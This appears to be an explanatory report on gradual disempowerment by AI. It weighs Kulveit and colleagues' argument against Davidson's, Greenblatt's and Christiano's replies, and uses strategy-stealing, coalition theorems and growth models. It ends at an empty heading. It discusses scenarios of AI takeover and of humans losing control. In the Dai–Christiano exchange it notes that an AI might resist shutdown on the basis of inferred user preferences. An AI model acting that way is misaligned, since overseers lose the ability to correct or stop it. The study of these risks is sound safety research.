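# Gradual Disempowerment by AI: Does Individual Power-Seeking Keep Humans in Control?

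## What is gradual disempowerment, and what is the dispute about?

Gradual disempowerment is the possible loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps, without a coordinated seizure of power by humans or machines. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment*, published online in January 2025. Later that year they made the same case in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. By October 2026 the idea had reached the general press, where CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* explained it with a story about a hammer factory.

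Researchers who write about catastrophic risk from AI mostly discuss two dangers. People could misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or an AI system could pursue its own aims and move abruptly to secure a decisive advantage, perhaps after deceiving its makers for a while. The second danger is a failure of alignment. An aligned AI tries to do what its principal, the person or body it acts for, wants, and much safety research aims to build such systems. Kulveit and colleagues claim that aligning AI systems would not be enough, because humans could lose control of the future even while each system does roughly what its operators ask.

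The worry predates the term "gradual disempowerment". In their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues trace it through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work of 2002 and 2014, the essayist Scott Alexander in 2016 and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2019 described one route to failure as "going out with a whimper". In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy said more bluntly that transferring decisions to AI removes control from humans altogether, though he added that this need not mean catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues mainly add an explanation of why institutions serve people in the first place and what happens when that reason goes away.

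### The argument in steps

Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce things that people want. Kulveit and colleagues think that nothing inherent in these systems guarantees this, and that two mechanisms have kept it true so far. The first is deliberate choice, as when people vote or decide what to buy. The second is that institutions need human labour and thought, which is easier to overlook because it has always been true. A treasury needs taxpayers, an army needs soldiers, and a firm needs staff and customers with wages to spend. People whose work is necessary can withhold it, so those who depend on them have a reason to keep them fed, educated and at least somewhat content.

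This second mechanism has never guaranteed decency. Governments have used human labour to seize property, revoke rights and organise genocide. But even those governments depended on people, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence left people with some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to support basic human needs.

AI that works better and more cheaply than people would remove this dependence. People would lose their wages, which are how most of them influence what gets produced. A government that taxes the profits of AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens feel represented. Kulveit, speaking to CBS News, compared such governments to today's oil states, which he said tend to be authoritarian because they rely on neither the taxes nor the votes of most of their citizens. The comparison shows that rulers who stop needing the public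 can stop answering to it. It doesn't support the idea that the rulers themselves lose power, since the rulers of oil states remain in control.

Culture is the least obvious of the three. AI systems would write more of the stories, make more of the music and provide more of the companionship. Also, belief systems that made their followers unable to work or unwilling to survive have until now tended to die with them. If human work stops mattering economically, groups with such beliefs no longer fall behind in production. Tom Davidson counts this among the paper's best points in his otherwise critical reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

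Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people. A media company, for instance, may earn more when its audience can't put their phones down. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to pursue these rewards more effectively than human employees do, so that existing harms grow along with new ones.

So far this shows only that institutions *could* drift away from human interests. A society might decide to keep people in their jobs and involved in decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition will make this hard to sustain, because decision-makers at every level will face pressure to cut human involvement, and "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." Nearly all of the argument depends on this step. People can decline to be replaced if the pressure is weak, but if it is strong enough, the preferences of any single firm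 or government hardly matter, because the ones that prefer humans won't last long. Davidson objects that the paper discusses the pressure too abstractly for a reader to judge its strength. The objection seems fair, since the argument depends on how strong the pressure is and the paper mostly describes only its direction.

The last step in the argument is that people who lose influence in one domain can't rely on another to defend it, for example by electing a government that protects jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect that defence to fail because the domains affect each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of the profit on lobbying and on swaying public opinion. Where they succeed, they will replace more workers and have more to spend. States will also gain new ways to shape what their citizens believe, which will make it harder for citizens to organise against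 either the companies or the state. Each loss makes the next more likely, and Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible.

*Gradual Disempowerment* defines people as disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes." It distinguishes relative from absolute loss. In a relative loss, the human share of influence shrinks, though people may well be richer than they are today. In an absolute loss, people can no longer secure what they need to live, so the process could end in extinction without any attack.

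### One company, handed over a year at a time

The hammer factory example helps explain the terms. In CBS News's version, the owner likes her staff and has known their families for years. Then a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and AI agents that run the office. Most customers want the cheapest hammer and don't care who made it, so she must automate or go out of business. She automates, and the story ends there, but it helps to follow her for a few more years.

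In the first year, an AI system orders the steel and a purchasing manager reads every order before it goes out. In the second year, he reads one in twenty, and the system has begun to set prices too. This is delegation, in which the owner lets an AI make decisions that she or her staff used to make. She still has control, which is the ability to direct a system's decisions, correct them and take them back. If she dislikes a supplier, she says so and the orders stop. If she comes to dislike the whole arrangement, the manager can go back to buying steel himself. She keeps control as long as she can still do these things, however many decisions the AI makes.

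By the sixth year the purchasing manager has retired and she has not replaced him. The AI bargains with the suppliers' AI systems around the clock, under contracts that nobody in the company has read. She still has every legal right she started with, including the right to switch the AI off. But no one left at the company knows how to do the job, and she would lose her customers if she spent a month buying steel at human speed. Her delegation has become a hand-off, meaning that she can no longer take it back in practice, though she could not say when that happened.

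Her case involves two separate causes. The first is loss of skill. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising what the agents do for them lose the ability to do it, and then have nobody to turn to when something breaks. The second is the disadvantage a company faces if it goes back to working without agents while its competitors do not. A company can treat the first cause by training people and keeping them in practice, but the second is harder because it depends on what everybody else does.

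Yampolskiy ranks types of control by how much initiative the AI takes. When a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, a car under what he calls explicit control halts at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where stopping is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and finds a rest stop. Under delegated control, at the far end of the scale, the car doesn't wait for a command and drives to the gym because a workout would do the passenger good. Yampolskiy says the AI is in control in that last case. But his scale is based on who chooses the goal, not on whether the passenger can still overrule the car, which is the difference between delegating a decision and giving up control. If the car picks the gym but turns around when told to, the passenger is still in control.

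Power is the ability to determine how resources are used, now and later. The factory owner might have lost control of her company's decisions without losing power. If the AI is aligned with her, the profits reach her account, and when she wants a clinic for the town, the AI finds the builders and pays them. She understands almost nothing about how her company works, but its resources still go where she wants them to. She would lose power if any firm that paid out its profits fell behind the firms that reinvested them. The AI would truthfully explain this to her every quarter, and she would agree to reinvest each time. She would still own the company, but she would never get to decide what its resources are used for.

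Both descriptions fit the same company in its sixth year. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is over which one would be typical.

In both cases, the former workers have lost their wages and the bargaining strength that came from being needed. If every industry changes as the hammer factory did and the owners end up like the woman with the clinic, the result is power concentration, in which a few humans hold nearly all the power and the rest hold almost none. If the owners end up like the woman who always reinvests, and ministers and generals are in the same position with their own AI systems, the result is total disempowerment, in which no human holds significant power. The difference may matter little to a laid-off toolmaker, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to prevent either outcome. Under power concentration, some people benefit and could in principle choose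 otherwise, while under total disempowerment there is nobody to persuade, tax or vote out.

### What the two sides disagree about

Kulveit and colleagues hold that humans can lose control without anyone coordinating to take it, because competition keeps rewarding whoever hands more decisions to AI, until people have handed over all of them. Their critics answer that ordinary self-interest is enough to prevent this. Shareholders, board members and heads of government want to keep their power, and if their AI is aligned, they can ask it which arrangements would make them lose that power and refuse those. On this view, they could let AI make nearly every decision and still have the final say over how the proceeds are used.

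The two sides debated in the comments under the post that presented the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place. Several of the paper's authors took part, and one granted that the self-interest objection was obvious and that the paper had not directly addressed it. The critics doubted that *all* humans would lose power while their AI systems were aligned with them. They still thought that a small group might use AI to seize power, that large numbers of people might die in conflicts along the way, and that most people might end up with very little. The authors replied that competition happens at many levels at once, and that agreements to restrain it may remain difficult even when everyone has excellent advice. Much of the later discussion was about whether keeping humans in charge puts a competitor at a one-time disadvantage or a permanent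 one.

Davidson's reply is the fullest statement of the critical side. He accepts several of the paper's mechanisms but finds them much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power than of how everyone could. A small elite, for example, could end up holding nearly everything without plotting to, just by letting markets and culture take their course. He has not found a scenario that works with aligned AI, disempowers every human and is about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup by people using it. He thinks coherent scenarios of total disempowerment with aligned AI exist, but guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. That figure deserves caution because Davidson describes his notes as very rough, the product of a couple of days. It is also a ratio, so it gives no probability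 for total disempowerment without a probability for the alternatives.

He also questions the paper's assumption that giving decisions to AI is bad in itself. Humans are selfish and often incompetent, he writes, and an aligned AI might handle hard problems so much better that people would gain effective control over their situation. Refusing to hand over decisions could then be the worse mistake. The factory owner with her clinic might agree if she can tell that the AI is aligned with her and will stay that way, because she would have no practical way to take control back after handing it over.

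The dispute is about what happens to human power if AI systems are aligned, meaning that they try to do what their principals want. If they are not aligned, Davidson too expects competition to push people into relying on them anyway, and he is then much more sympathetic to the paper's argument. One of the paper's authors argued on LessWrong that nobody is entitled to assume alignment will be solved, so the risk would matter even if aligned AI did remove it. Because the dispute assumes alignment, an AI system that disobeys its operators is weak evidence for either side. A company that can no longer do without an obedient AI system is directly relevant.

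## Why might self-interested people keep power while AI decides for them?

The main argument against total disempowerment starts from the fact that people who have power usually want to keep it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He doubts that every human would lose power if AI were aligned and the alignment tax were small. The alignment tax is the speed or performance a competitor gives up to keep its AI aligned and its humans in control. A comment under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a summary of the paper, credits Greenblatt and the researcher Fabien Roger with the view that gradual disempowerment is a problem but not an existential threat by itself.

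Spread over several comments, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their power, and they vote and decide accordingly.
2. Aligned AI can tell them which ways of running a company or a government would cost them that power.
3. They therefore reject those arrangements and choose ones that preserve or increase it.
4. They can let AI make nearly every decision along the way, provided that they still determine who spends the profits.
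5. Some humans therefore keep most of the power, even if nobody coordinates with anybody else.

The advice can work for people who aren't wise, but only if they ask for it. Greenblatt expects developers to train AI systems as advisers, and people to ask them what would happen under different ways of governing a company or a country. He can imagine an ambitious group deluding the public or cutting other people off from honest AI advisers, but he doesn't believe that leaders would put off asking until their own organisations had already deluded them.

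A defender of the paper objected that taking advice would be far too slow. Once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, a firm that waits days for its directors to think will lose to one that doesn't. Greenblatt answered that he had never proposed having people approve each decision. He thinks the owner of a very capable AI that is aligned with her does better to let it decide everything than to take its advice and decide for herself. On this view, the owner of the hammer factory can let the AI order steel without reading the orders, but before she signs the contracts that make her purchasing manager unnecessary, she needs to ask whether she will still be able to direct the profits in ten years. She might face such a question only a few times in her life.

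Nor does she need to understand how her company works. In the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one of its authors said he had little sense of what his own stocks were doing, and that many chief executives don't really understand most of what goes on in their companies. A critic agreed, but pointed out that companies still don't stray very far from what their shareholders want, which is why people are happy to buy shares. This is decent evidence that ownership can work without understanding. But human managers run these companies under laws that human officials enforce, so the evidence doesn't settle whether capital income would keep flowing to people without those managers and officials.

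Greenblatt claims that no coordination is necessary, which matters because "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that agreements to restrain competition will be difficult. He says that shareholders who vote against losing their power are only looking after themselves, so they don't need an agreement with anyone. He grants that people will waste resources on fighting and corruption, but he thinks this mostly moves power inefficiently from some humans to others, and matters here only if it consumes a substantial fraction of all human resources. He asks his opponents to explain why, in the long run, neither humans nor successors they had chosen would control how computing power is used.

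He also conceded that the argument isn't conclusive. In principle, everyone could seek power and still end up with a negligible amount, because each person's efforts harm the others and something non-human gains what they lose. This could happen even if the technical problem of alignment were solved. But he didn't see a very plausible case for it, and he thought the paper hadn't made one.

The concession shows the weak point in the argument, which is the step from what each person chooses to what all of them get. Suppose fifty boats fish on one lake, and each captain has an honest AI adviser. The adviser can truthfully tell a captain that the fish will be gone in five years whether or not he stops, so he does best for himself by continuing to fish. Because the same is true of every captain, the lake empties even though all fifty got excellent advice. The example would fully match Greenblatt's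 concession only if something other than a person ended up with the fish. Self-interest protects people's power only when a person's own choice noticeably affects how much power they keep. A controlling shareholder voting on her company's structure is in that position, but it's less clear that a company choosing how to compete with a thousand others is.

### How would a head of state lose power?

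In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson tests the idea on the people who would be hardest to disempower, the few dozen who control the dominant countries and the leading AI companies. He finds it hard to imagine how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies could lose their power if alignment were solved.

Davidson thinks people in power would want truthful AI and could have it, so they would learn in advance that they were about to lose their power. They would then lose it only if they failed to agree on how to prevent this. He grants that such a failure is possible in theory, but he thinks agreement would be easy because there are so few of them and AI could help them negotiate. They would also deal with one another repeatedly. Each side may gain by cheating in a single deal, but when both expect many more deals, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation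 the better choice. If they still couldn't agree, he suggests that as a last resort they could shelter in bunkers or have their brains scanned while fierce economic or military competition continued. Afterwards they would control whatever their AI delegates had won.

Davidson's argument relies on a small group reaching agreement, while Greenblatt's holds that individuals would keep power without any agreement. This difference helps the critics, because a flaw in one argument wouldn't undermine the other. But Davidson's argument is most convincing for a few dozen people and gets weaker as the number grows. It is much better at ruling out total disempowerment than power concentration, which he readily accepts.

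The bunker is also a strange way to keep power, because the people inside would have no say over how anyone used resources during the competition. They would have a claim on the winnings, but it would be worth something only if the competition ended and their delegates then obeyed them. This is fine if the delegates are perfectly aligned, but it means that in the worst case Davidson considers, people would have power only after the competition ended.

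Davidson is less worried than most about humans giving up decisions because he separates the pressure to stop supervising AI from any pressure to stop owning what it earns. A person can match the most ruthless competitor by letting her AI make as much money as possible without oversight, and she still owns the money. Davidson expects humans to do almost none of the work or decision-making, and he compares letting them make the big decisions to letting a ten-year-old do it. He cares whether the decisions are good for people, or are ones they would have wanted.

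When Davidson says that delegating to aligned AI could increase people's effective control, he means that more of what they want would happen. A minister who personally approves every step of a flood defence plan she doesn't understand can stop or change any of it, but the city may still flood. If she lets an aligned AI run the whole project, she gains power over the outcome, because the city probably stays dry, but she loses control over the process and after some years may be unable to take the project back. Davidson's defence of delegation is persuasive about power, but it depends on the AI being aligned. He accepts this, since he defends letting AI replace human decision-makers once there is strong evidence that it is deeply aligned.

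Davidson's guess that total disempowerment with aligned AI is ten times less likely than the alternatives compares their overall probabilities. The chance of total disempowerment if alignment is solved would be higher than its overall chance, because it can happen with aligned AI only if alignment is solved. Suppose, for illustration, that the alternatives, power concentration and misalignment catastrophe, together have a 40% chance, and that there is an even chance of solving alignment. Under Davidson's ratio, total disempowerment with aligned AI then has a 4% chance overall, but an 8% chance if alignment is solved. Someone who thought alignment unlikely to be solved would need to raise the second figure further. Davidson also wrote out the strongest case he could against his own view, in which people stop wanting AI that tells them the truth, and found it more convincing than he had expected.

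### Copying the rival

People who want to keep power may still lose it, particularly to a rival that cares only about growing. The critics draw formal support from the idea that people can do whatever such a rival does.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. He hopes that humans would then end up with at least 99% of the future, measured by how the universe's resources get used. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, all 100 competitors can expect equal shares, which gives humans an expected 99% of the total.

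In *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, Jessica Taylor proved a result of this kind for a simplified contest. In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action. Player i receives a share s_i(x, a_1, ..., a_n), which depends on everyone's actions and on x, a fact about the environment that the players may not know. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1. The game is symmetric if any two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players, and its policy is a probability distribution over its members' actions.

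Taylor's theorem applies to any coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players in a symmetric unit-sum game, for any whole number k above 1. Given the other coalitions' policies, this coalition has a policy that earns it at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever x is.

The proof works like Christiano's example, where k is 100. The large coalition splits into k − 1 groups, each the size of the opposing coalition, and any players left over can do as they like. Each group independently chooses its actions from the same probability distribution as the opponent. Because the game is symmetric, each group expects the same share as the opponent. These k equal shares can't add up to more than 1, so the opponent expects at most 1/k and the large coalition gets the rest.

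In the proof, the groups act separately, so the large coalition needs no more coordination than its opponent has. This fits Greenblatt's claim that people could keep power without coordinating. The proof also doesn't require anyone in the large coalition to know x. If the opponent has worked out which resources will turn out to be valuable, a group that copies its policy benefits from that knowledge too.

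The theorem protects only majorities. Taylor also proved that, in some symmetric games, any majority can take nearly everything. Suppose a hundred players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number divide the shares. If 51 of them secretly agree on a random number, each of the other 49 has one chance in a thousand of naming it. Together those 49, nearly half the players, can expect less than a thousandth of the shares. So humans as a whole may have a guarantee that doesn't extend to any particular group of them, which leaves room for extreme concentration of power.

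Even a majority can get less than its proportional share. Suppose five players each stake a fifth of the total and choose red or blue. Those who pick the less popular colour keep their stakes and divide the losers' stakes. Two allies choose one colour each. The best the other three can do is split two and one, which gives them half of the total, although they are 60% of the players. A commenter under *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* pointed out that, for similar reasons, nobody can improve on Taylor's guarantee, because a coalition of just under two thirds may get no more than half. The gap disappears at 99 to 1, where the human groups divide evenly, but it could be large if humans held only a modest majority.

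Taylor saw a major problem in applying the theorem. The majority has to know something about its opponent's strategy to copy it, and in the real world the best action depends on each party's situation. A mining company can't copy a rival's decision to dig at a particular spot, because the rival is already digging there. It would have to copy the rival's way of choosing spots, and Taylor thought it wasn't obvious how to infer that from the rival's actions. The theorem also assumes that the total to be divided is fixed, but a destructive race would shrink it.

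### From a theorem to an assumption

Christiano proposed a less exact version that might hold outside a game. His strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it. Flexibility matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can start planning for that today.

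The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a type of proof in game theory. Christiano pictures the aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival used to find a strategy, rather than spying on the rival and imitating its moves. This partly answers Taylor's worry. For example, if the rival makes money by trading, the aligned AI can trade in the same way and put the profits in a different bank account.

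Some strategies are harder to copy. Someone can gain influence by helping people who share their values, and this works better for common values than for rare ones. A majority can therefore copy this strategy from a minority, but not the other way round. Christiano also mentions a parliament with obscure rules, where a clever manoeuvre might favour one set of values in a way that supporters of another set couldn't copy.

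The dispute about gradual disempowerment concerns aligned AI systems, so the dangerous rival is a company or state whose people have stopped asking for anything except growth. Greenblatt applies the same reasoning to this rival. An AI that represents people can seek power exactly as an AI representing nobody would. The only differences are that it lets those people decide what the resources are eventually used for, and spends a tiny fraction of the resources on keeping them alive.

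*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* uses an investment example to show why copying matters so much. An investor with $100 mistakenly gives $50 to a competing fund and can't get it back, so each has $50. If the fund then triples its money every year while she only doubles hers, her share of their combined wealth falls to 40% after one year, about 12% after five, and less than 2% after ten. The mistake cost her only half of the wealth, and she loses most of the rest of her share because the fund grows faster. If she could copy the fund's strategy, she would keep half.

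For the same reason, it matters whether a failure of strategy-stealing reduces people's share once or keeps slowing their growth. After a one-off loss, people can hold on to the smaller share they have left, but continually slower growth can shrink their share to almost nothing, even if the loss in any single year is small.

### Eleven ways it could fail

Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail. He doesn't sort them by how long the damage lasts, so the last column below is this report's judgment, based on whether each failure would keep giving the rival an advantage.

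| Failure | Where the rival's advantage comes from | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build powerful AI but can't make it pursue their aims | Continuing until someone solves alignment |
| Value drift | New generations want different things from their parents | Continuing, generation by generation |
| Other alignment problems | Institutions with some aims are easier to build and run than others | Continuing |
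| Human fragility | Humans depend on ecosystems and can die of plagues, so a rival can threaten them | One-off if people can protect themselves for good |
| Persuasion as fragility | A rival can change what an AI's user wants | Continuing while users talk to outsiders |
| Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to argue people into than others | Continuing |
| Bargaining | A small group can threaten destruction unless it gets a bigger share | One-off if the settlement holds |
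| Recklessness | Some competitors accept risks of catastrophe that others refuse | Continuing |
| Unity and coordination | Groups with simple, explicit aims cooperate more easily | Continuing until others cooperate as well |
| Simulations | Part of a civilisation's influence might run through simulations of it | Unclear |
| Other preferences | People want things besides long-run influence | One-off, according to Christiano |

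Most of the list falls under continuing losses, which looks bad for the critics, though Christiano thought several of these were unlikely to matter much. He wasn't very worried about reckless competitors, because he thought anyone trying to kill everyone would be more likely to succeed than someone who merely took risks. He thought people could match the unity of simpler-minded rivals reasonably well, for instance by pooling their resources and holding a lottery for the total, or by agreeing on fair ways to divide what they produced together. He was less sure about bargaining, and could imagine it mattering a lot. In his example, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the other 99% have no comparable threat.

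Christiano ranked the failure to align AI as the most important of the eleven, but the dispute about gradual disempowerment assumes that AI is aligned, which changes how the other ten rank. He worried less about institutions with their own aims because he considered them weaker than humans. He thought that a company is powerful mostly because its employees and shareholders gain from it, and that bureaucracies were poor at defending themselves. But he wrote that he would worry more about institutions if AI alignment weren't an issue, and the paper's concerns about institutions apply to that case.

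Christiano wasn't very worried about value drift, in which new generations replace the values of old ones, partly because he saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years. The handover from one generation to the next would then be optional. Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same shift to machine decision-making as the danger.

Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Christiano's post, grouped the failures under three causes: some goals make it easier to gain influence, people can gain by threatening or reducing the total, and humans care about things other than influence. Christiano claims that the last cause produces only a one-off loss, and much of the critics' confidence also rests on that claim.

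Christiano imagines that unaligned AI holds 1% of the world and spends everything on influencing the future, while humans hold 99% and spend only a tenth of it that way. The AI ends up with around 10% of the influence because it competes with only a tenth of the humans' money. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage, since whatever humans set aside can grow as fast as the AI's money. He adds that a majority could recover some of the loss by taxing savers.

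This is right only if people leave the money invested instead of living off it. Suppose people start with 99% of the wealth and both sides earn 10% a year, but people spend three percentage points of their return while the AI reinvests everything. The AI catches up after about 166 years, and after 300 years people are down to about 2%. So the loss is one-off only for someone who can postpone spending until the competition is over. The factory owner who reinvests every quarter keeps her share of the economy, but she can't spend it before the competition ends without starting to lose it.

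In the comments under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a defender of the paper suggested that a leader might happily agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let his AI run his domain without restriction. If many people made such bargains, they would also put pressure on those who cared about the longer term, who would still have to remain competitive in the short run. A person who wants power only for a lifetime satisfies Greenblatt's first premise, that people want to keep their power, without protecting anything afterwards.

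Christiano saw a similar problem with scruples. If some people refuse to gain resources by ruthless means, competitors without such scruples could pull ahead. He thought this would probably make the assumption fail unless the majority could agree to crush those competitors. The argument would then require an agreement that it didn't originally need.

A participant in the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues extended Christiano's reasoning to people who won't listen to their AI advisers. These people would lose influence, but those who listened could keep matching any rival. If only 1% of humans listened properly, human control over the future might fall by a factor of a hundred. The participant considered this a one-time loss, well short of total disempowerment.

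A one-off loss is safe only if it leaves humans with most of the resources. Taylor's guarantee applies only to majorities, and Christiano says that a minority can't necessarily copy a majority's strategies. If careless people let 99% of resources pass out of human hands, the humans holding the remaining 1% are a minority. They might still do well, especially against many divided rivals, but the theorem no longer gives them any reason to expect it. Early losses therefore matter more than later ones.

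Christiano thought that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is close enough for people to act as if it were while they study the ways it could fail. He also noted that a large human coalition could stop a minority from doing harm, rather than only copy its strategy. In a poll attached to his post, 23 readers estimated the probability that the approximation is good enough to act on. The median was 28%, and only four readers went above 50%. This small, self-selected group wasn't asked to assume that alignment had been solved, so their doubts may mostly concern misalignment, which this dispute leaves out. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, found the argument plausible where people had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting among themselves, but he was confused about how the world would get into that position. This is less of a puzzle for gradual disempowerment,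 since humans hold practically all resources at the outset, though the requirement that they not fight among themselves is harder to meet.

### An AI that respects its user's mistakes

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, raised a more basic objection in the comments under Christiano's post. Christiano wanted AI to be corrigible, which roughly means that its user can correct it and switch it off. Dai pointed out that users make all kinds of mistakes that an ideal strategist with the same goals would avoid. If a corrigible AI respects those mistakes, it will do much worse than an AI that understands the goals and optimises for them, and rivals can exploit the mistakes. For example, a user may fail to understand a subtle strategy, and it's hard to see how she could then have her AI copy it.

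Suppose the hammer factory's main competitor starts buying up port capacity that won't matter for another eight years. The owner's AI immediately understands why, but she doesn't. The AI can wait until she is convinced, in which case it buys late and pays more, or it can overrule her and buy now.

Christiano replied that the user would give the AI a broader instruction than Dai had in mind. Rather than telling it to start a car company because she had heard that those were profitable, she would tell it to make money and ensure she kept control of the company and its profits. Better still, she would tell it to acquire flexible influence that she could use to get what she wanted. An AI with such broad instructions can buy the port capacity without waiting for her to understand why.

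Dai wasn't satisfied, because Christiano's earlier writing had described AI that served much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a software bug. Dai suspected Christiano of relying on narrow wishes when he argued that the AI would be safe and on broad ones when he argued that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were only a step in training, and that the finished AI would follow what its user would prefer on reflection, including her preference to stay in control.

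An AI that follows its user's considered preferences might conclude that, on reflection, she would want it to keep running, and so resist when she tried to shut it down. Christiano agreed that following someone's considered preferences is different from being corrigible. He thought it might be wise to make AI corrigible in every case as a safeguard, even where the user wouldn't choose that on reflection. But an AI that has to accept corrections also has to accept mistaken ones, which was Dai's original complaint.

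In a separate exchange under the post, Dai asked what would happen if a user didn't realise that a resource was valuable. Christiano answered that if the user expects other people's resources to prove more useful than her own, her AI serves her better by gathering what they gather, though he said he might be missing something. Dai replied that this was like playing chess against a superhuman AI. He would know that his opponent was getting into better positions, but that wouldn't help him. His only option would be to let his own AI make all his moves and play to win.

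Christiano's position holds up for a user who gives a broad instruction and rarely interferes, because her AI can compete as well as anyone's and she keeps the gains. It helps much less if she wants to correct the AI along the way, since each mistaken correction sets her back against a rival who interferes less. So strategy-stealing protects a user's power better than it protects her control. The factory owner falls behind if she overrules her AI about the port and turns out to be wrong. She can keep up by never overruling it, but then everything depends on the AI still being aligned with her when she finally asks for the money.

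## Does keeping humans in charge put a competitor at a lasting disadvantage?

Greenblatt thinks an owner who lets her AI run everything can keep up with any rival and still decide how the profits are spent. In the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, the defender who had called human decision-making too slow answered him with a model of two teams. Each team has some humans and their AI, and the humans start in charge. Team A's humans ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's humans ask for the same, but require a guarantee that they will stay in charge. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. The defender predicted that Team A would survive but its humans would no longer be in charge.

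B's AI can choose only among plans that keep its humans in charge, while A's AI can choose among those plans and all the others. B's best plan therefore can't beat A's, and it will be worse unless the most powerful plan happens to leave the humans in charge. The defender didn't say how much worse, and didn't need to, because only the stronger team survives, however small the gap.

### Greenblatt's version

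Greenblatt thought the model was reasonable but wanted to change several things. He asked why both teams couldn't survive, and whether B would lose power once or go on losing it. He preferred to imagine two AI companies at the start of a period of extremely rapid progress, with governments and everybody else doing nothing. Company A's only goal is for AI systems descended from its own to have power. Company B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, so a tiny disadvantage no longer decides the contest.

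He also relaxed B's condition. B's humans now try to maximize their expected power rather than guarantee that they stay in charge, so they will accept a small risk of losing everything if the likely gain is large enough. This helps B a good deal because certainty requires large sacrifices. It also seems more realistic, since shareholders and presidents often take risks with their power.

If alignment is solved, Greenblatt thinks B's AI can match A's at negligible cost. Even if the winner takes everything, B then wins almost half the time.

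If alignment isn't solved, B has to spend time on it. Greenblatt supposed that B delays for a month to do more safety work than A does for commercial reasons. He guessed that the month might give B a 50% chance of success, which could mean either solving alignment or building AI systems that actively try to keep humans in power and to align themselves better. B now stays ahead only if its head start was more than a month. The possible head starts span six months, and two of those six lie above one month, so the calculation is:

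2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

B's chance of winning is a third of what it was. The result depends heavily on how close the race is. If neither company could be more than a month ahead, B would lose every race because of the delay. If the lead could be up to a year either way, B would win about 23% of the time, close to the 25% it would win if the delay had no effect and only the alignment work could fail.

Greenblatt didn't consider the 1/6 case an example of gradual disempowerment. B loses there because it fails to align its AI or because it falls behind a company whose people don't care about staying in control. If A's people did care, the two companies could in principle agree to both take the month. For a dispute that assumes aligned AI, his "almost half" is the more relevant number, and it holds only if B faces no further disadvantages.

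### Paying once or paying every year

Greenblatt suspected that he and the defender disagreed mainly about whether the disadvantage would last. He thought B would make progress by bearing an alignment tax once, while the defender seemed to expect B to bear it forever.

Suppose that A and B start at the same size. B loses a fraction h of its resources at the outset and then grows more slowly than A, by g a year. If growth compounds continuously, B's size relative to A's after t years is:

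(1 − h) × e^(−gt)

A one-off loss changes only h, while a lasting tax changes g. The table gives B's size as a percentage of A's.

| Years | One-off loss of 10% | Growing 1 percentage point a year more slowly | Growing 5 percentage points a year more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| 14 | 90% | 87% | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | 61% | 8% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | under 1% |

B's relative size halves every 0.69/g years, or about every 14 years if the gap is five percentage points. After a little more than two years, that gap has reduced B's relative size by more than the one-off loss.

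How quickly the gap widens may depend on how fast the economy is growing. If B does everything 10% more slowly than A, B's size relative to A halves every time A doubles ten times. In an economy that grows 3% a year, ten doublings take about 230 years, and B's owners could reasonably ignore the problem. If AI made the economy double every year, the same halving would take ten years. A small delay that hardly matters to a company today could therefore be serious under the rapid growth that both sides have in mind.

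B's growth disadvantage can also end. If B starts at A's size, grows five percentage points more slowly for ten years, and then matches A's growth rate, it stays at about 61% of A's size. B may still get richer in absolute terms throughout, so its falling share is dangerous mainly if A can use its greater size against B, for example by outbidding it for land or threatening it.

EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits Christiano with two approaches to such a tax, finding ways to pay it and reducing it. A competitor can pay a one-off tax and carry on, but it can pay a lasting tax indefinitely only if its rivals pay too, so somebody has to reduce the tax or negotiate. It therefore matters a great deal which disadvantages of keeping humans in charge would persist once AI was aligned.

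### Waiting for someone to approve

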